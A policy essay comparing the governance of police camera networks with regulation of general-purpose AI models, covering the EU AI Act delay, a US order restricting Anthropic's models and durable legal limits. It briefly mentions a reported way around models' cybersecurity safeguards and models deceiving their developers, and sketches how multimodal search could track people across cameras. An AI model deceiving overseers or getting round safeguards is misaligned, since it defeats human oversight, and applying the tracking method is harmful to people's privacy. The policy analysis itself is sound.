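The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. The rules for high-risk uses, which include recognising people from a distance by their faces, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

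The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025. Providers must document their models and summarise the training data. If a model poses *systemic risk*, their further duties include testing it, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. The act initially presumes systemic risk when training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and in serious cases ask the provider to withdraw or recall the model (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

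The EU therefore delayed its rules on use while its rules on models went ahead. A change of government doesn't explain this, because Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when the act passed and when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. A better explanation is that the high-risk rules need working authorities in 27 countries and apply to a great many suppliers and users, whereas only a handful of companies develop the largest models. Even so, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for work on the model rules by 2030.

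The delay also leaves more existing systems outside the rules. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the requirements. Suppliers now have sixteen more months to make that first sale. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The postponed rules include the duty in the European Commission's *Article 26* to get approval within 48 hours for a retrospective search for a suspect. Hungary's face search has been running since 2016, so it may not have to meet this duty until 2030, after the country's next scheduled election.

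A new Commission could also loosen the rules on models by raising the computing threshold. The act lets it do this without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months.

### American rules and the June withdrawal

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act impose transparency and safety duties on frontier developers, according to the Hoover Institution. A third state had passed a similar law by August 2026. These laws are statutes, so a new governor can't repeal them alone, but the federal government might override them. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that seeks to displace state AI laws, and in March 2026 his administration asked Congress to legislate.

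Federal rules have been easier to reverse. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The order was no more durable for regulating models rather than uses, because the next president could revoke it by signing another order.

The Trump administration then changed its own policy. It staunchly favoured innovation until Anthropic unveiled a model called Mythos in April 2026 (Rinehart 2026, *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*). Mythos raised fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, now seemed to favour a staggered release for such models (Hyperdimensional, *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*). In June a new executive order set up a voluntary evaluation process that, according to its text, was not a licensing regime.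 The same week, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework and two members of Congress had a bipartisan draft bill (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the department cited a possible way around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone until 1 July. The order was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026)).

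A government may have good reason to act fast if a model could help attackers break into hospitals. But the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the order was opaque and that nobody could have planned for it. Lawfare reported that the government did not plan to impose similar controls on comparable models from other companies. Pete Hegseth, who had ended the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic that spring, publicly celebrated the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that by August the administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria.

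A later president would inherit this practice and could use it against a developer that had criticised the government. Without published criteria, the developer would find it hard to prove unfair treatment, and Congress would have no clear text to amend.

### How models differ from cameras

A model is much easier to copy than a camera network, so it matters whether the developer keeps the weights or publishes them.

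| | Camera network | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | The cameras, but often not the software | What the developer or customer discloses | The model, but not who is running it |
| Who can switch it off | The owner, often one site at a time | The developer, for everyone at once | Each holder, for their own copy |
| What a later government needs to restart it | New cameras, or a changed setting if the old ones are still up | The developer's cooperation | A computer and a saved copy |

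Plymouth, Minnesota, needed more than a week after its council's vote to get its number-plate cameras unplugged. Anthropic was able to cut off two models worldwide without sending anyone to a site. But the company kept the models' weights, so the cutoff was more like turning cameras off than taking them down. A developer can also use its central control to weaken a safeguard for every customer at once, and a government may press the developer to do so.

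Nobody can recall published weights. The AI Office could order a provider to remove its download page, but the office would have no practical way to reach every copy. Suppose 1,000 people have copies and each would obey a recall with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survives is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004

Howard concludes that trying to control models is pointless because they are easy to copy. Anderljung and colleagues treat the same fact as a reason to assess models before release. I think their argument is stronger, at least for the most dangerous abilities, because a developer can publish a model later if it turns out to be harmless but can't take back a published one that turns out to be dangerous. However, the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases may concentrate power in a few companies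 and government agencies, and draw attention away from fixing the weaknesses that attackers use.

Withholding a model also gives less protection against a future government than removing cameras does. If rebuilding a camera network takes three years, a government with a five-year term can use it for at most two. If an open model catches up with the best closed one in six months, a government that can't get the closed model can use the open one for the remaining four and a half years.

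The harms differ as well. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as the Center for American Progress summarises it, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into deliberate misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. The camera cases mostly concern one kind of misuse, in which officials turn a working system against people. They offer little evidence about a criminal who uses a model to design a weapon, or about a model that deceives its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules on use are poorly suited to deception, because it arises in training and users can rarely detect it. Someone could accept everything the camera cases show about rules on use and still want strict rules for models because of these other risks.

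Rules for models may also do little about surveillance by the state. A model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and still be very good at summarising what a million people did last month. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security or military purposes. In the United States, the administration decides which models may be released and is also a major customer for them.

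Withholding general-purpose models would deprive people of far more benefits than banning facial recognition, since they use these models for everything from translation to medical research. Limiting capability by restricting the model's access to data is more practical. A police force with stored footage may need only new software to reconstruct where people went last month, but it can't do this without the footage, even if it has a language model.

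### Searching old footage in plain language

Software can already search footage for a face. A model that handles both pictures and text lets an officer search for almost anything they can describe:

1. The model turns each frame, or each person in it, into a list of numbers, much as face software makes a template.
2. An officer types a description, such as "man in a green jacket pushing a bicycle".
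3. The model turns the description into the same kind of list.
4. The software ranks the pictures whose numbers are closest to the description's.
5. A language model can then summarise the best results, for example as a route with times.

Software can give existing cameras new capabilities. In November 2026, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, expected video analytics to "radically evolve the capabilities of traditional surveillance cameras" and facial recognition to spread to police body-worn cameras. Some British police have already tried similar tools, such as BriefCam.

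Software saves a great deal of labour. A borough with 2,000 cameras, about as many as Hammersmith and Fulham had in 2024, records 48,000 hours of footage a day. Watching it all would take 6,400 people working seven and a half hours each. Software that indexes one frame a second and stores a kilobyte of numbers for each frame would produce about 173 gigabytes a day, which fits on an ordinary disk.

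A jacket seems a poor way to identify anyone, because many people own the same one. But the software can also use time and place. Suppose 50,000 people pass a camera in a day and one in 1,000 wears a jacket like the suspect's. A search of the whole day would return about 50 people. If the suspect left the previous camera's view a moment ago, the software needs to check only those who pass in the next three minutes. With a steady flow of people, the expected number of others in a similar jacket is

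(50,000 ÷ 1,440) × 3 × 0.001 ≈ 0.1

Software can therefore follow someone across a town without recognising their face. These figures are invented, and crowds, poor light or a change of clothes would make tracking harder. Results in France's Olympic trial varied widely with the place and the task, which is a reason for caution about such software in general. Inaccurate software could still harm people, since officers might act on wrong results.

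San Francisco's ban and Hungary's list of permitted searches both concern faces, so neither would cover *gait recognition*, which identifies people by how they walk. The EU AI Act's definition of *biometric identification*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, is wider and covers automated recognition of behavioural as well as physical features to establish who somebody is. The table compares these rules with a broader one that would cover any automated tracking of a person.

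| What the software searches for | Rule on facial recognition | EU rules on biometric identification | Rule on tracking by any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A face | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A way of walking | Not covered | Covered if the aim is to identify the person | Covered |
| A jacket or bag | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| A written description | Not covered | Unclear, and may depend on the description | Covered |

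The broader rule also has a drawback. It could restrict a search for a lost child in a yellow coat, so legislators would need to write exceptions, which a later government could widen.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. If so, legislators may have time to write rules for each use. But surveillance can spread faster where the data and equipment already exist, as ICE's Mobile Fortify app did.

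### Designing limits that last

Putting a limit in a statute makes changes to it visible, but doesn't always prevent them. Nobody outside the Department of Homeland Security can be sure whether its facial recognition directive still applies, whereas anyone could read the bill that loosened Hungary's rules, though it passed in two days. Germany's bar on reusing toll data has lasted much longer. Its wording would suit general-purpose AI because it allows the data to be used for one purpose and no other. A statute could similarly let a city use traffic footage to manage traffic and prohibit every other search, whatever software the city has, so legislators would not have to predict what the next model can do.

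Deletion by default also protects against software that doesn't exist yet, because it leaves less footage to analyse. A network of 2,000 cameras that keeps footage for 30 days stores 1.44 million hours. Keeping it for seven days reduces that to 336,000 hours, and New Hampshire's three-minute limit for number-plate records would reduce it to 100. Deletion has to be automatic, because British police still hold photographs of people never convicted, years after a court ruled against the practice. Where police use AI to search footage, the law should also require them to delete the index and any summaries, which could otherwise reveal a person's movements after the footage has gone. The drawback is that if detectives hear of a crime too late, the footage will already have been deleted.

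How reliable a technical block is depends on who can remove it. The French gendarmerie could reinstall BriefCam, and a council can switch on the facial recognition built into its cameras. A developer that hosts a model can refuse every customer's requests to track people, but it can also decide later to allow them.

The law can require such blocks. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned the sale of AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Providers may still develop the underlying ability to make images. Legislators could write a similar rule for software that tracks people through camera footage. It would work best for hosted models, whose users don't have the weights.

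The camera cases offer only indirect evidence about independent licensing. San Francisco came close to it by requiring police to get the Board of Supervisors' approval for new surveillance technology, but the board is elected, and voters weakened the requirement in 2024. Britain's camera commissioner could only advise, and the post was vacant for more than a year while the cameras kept running. If a licensing law prohibited new AI systems until the regulator approved them, a government could not loosen the rules by leaving the regulator's post empty. But Howard fears that a board with power over AI development would serve the established companies, and the June order shows how a government might use such power against a company it dislikes. A licensing law would therefore need to include published criteria and a right of appeal for developers.

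The camera cases offer better support for setting rules before deployment. Boston banned facial recognition when its police said they weren't using it, and the ban has lasted. In New Orleans, officers who had come to rely on live alerts kept using the network after the council declined to authorise the alerts. A city could require a public vote before anyone connects a general-purpose model to its camera archive, much as Howard would require disclosure for sensitive infrastructure. For national governments, Lawfare recommends developing standard ways to evaluate open models now, so that officials have options besides a crackdown or acceptance when the next powerful one appears.

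A city that runs a trial should say beforehand what result would end it. Clear test results helped Amsterdam drop its welfare software, whereas France extended its Olympic experiment after an inconclusive evaluation. A council could require its police to compare the software with ordinary detective work over six months, and to disconnect the model and delete the index if the software doesn't solve more cases.
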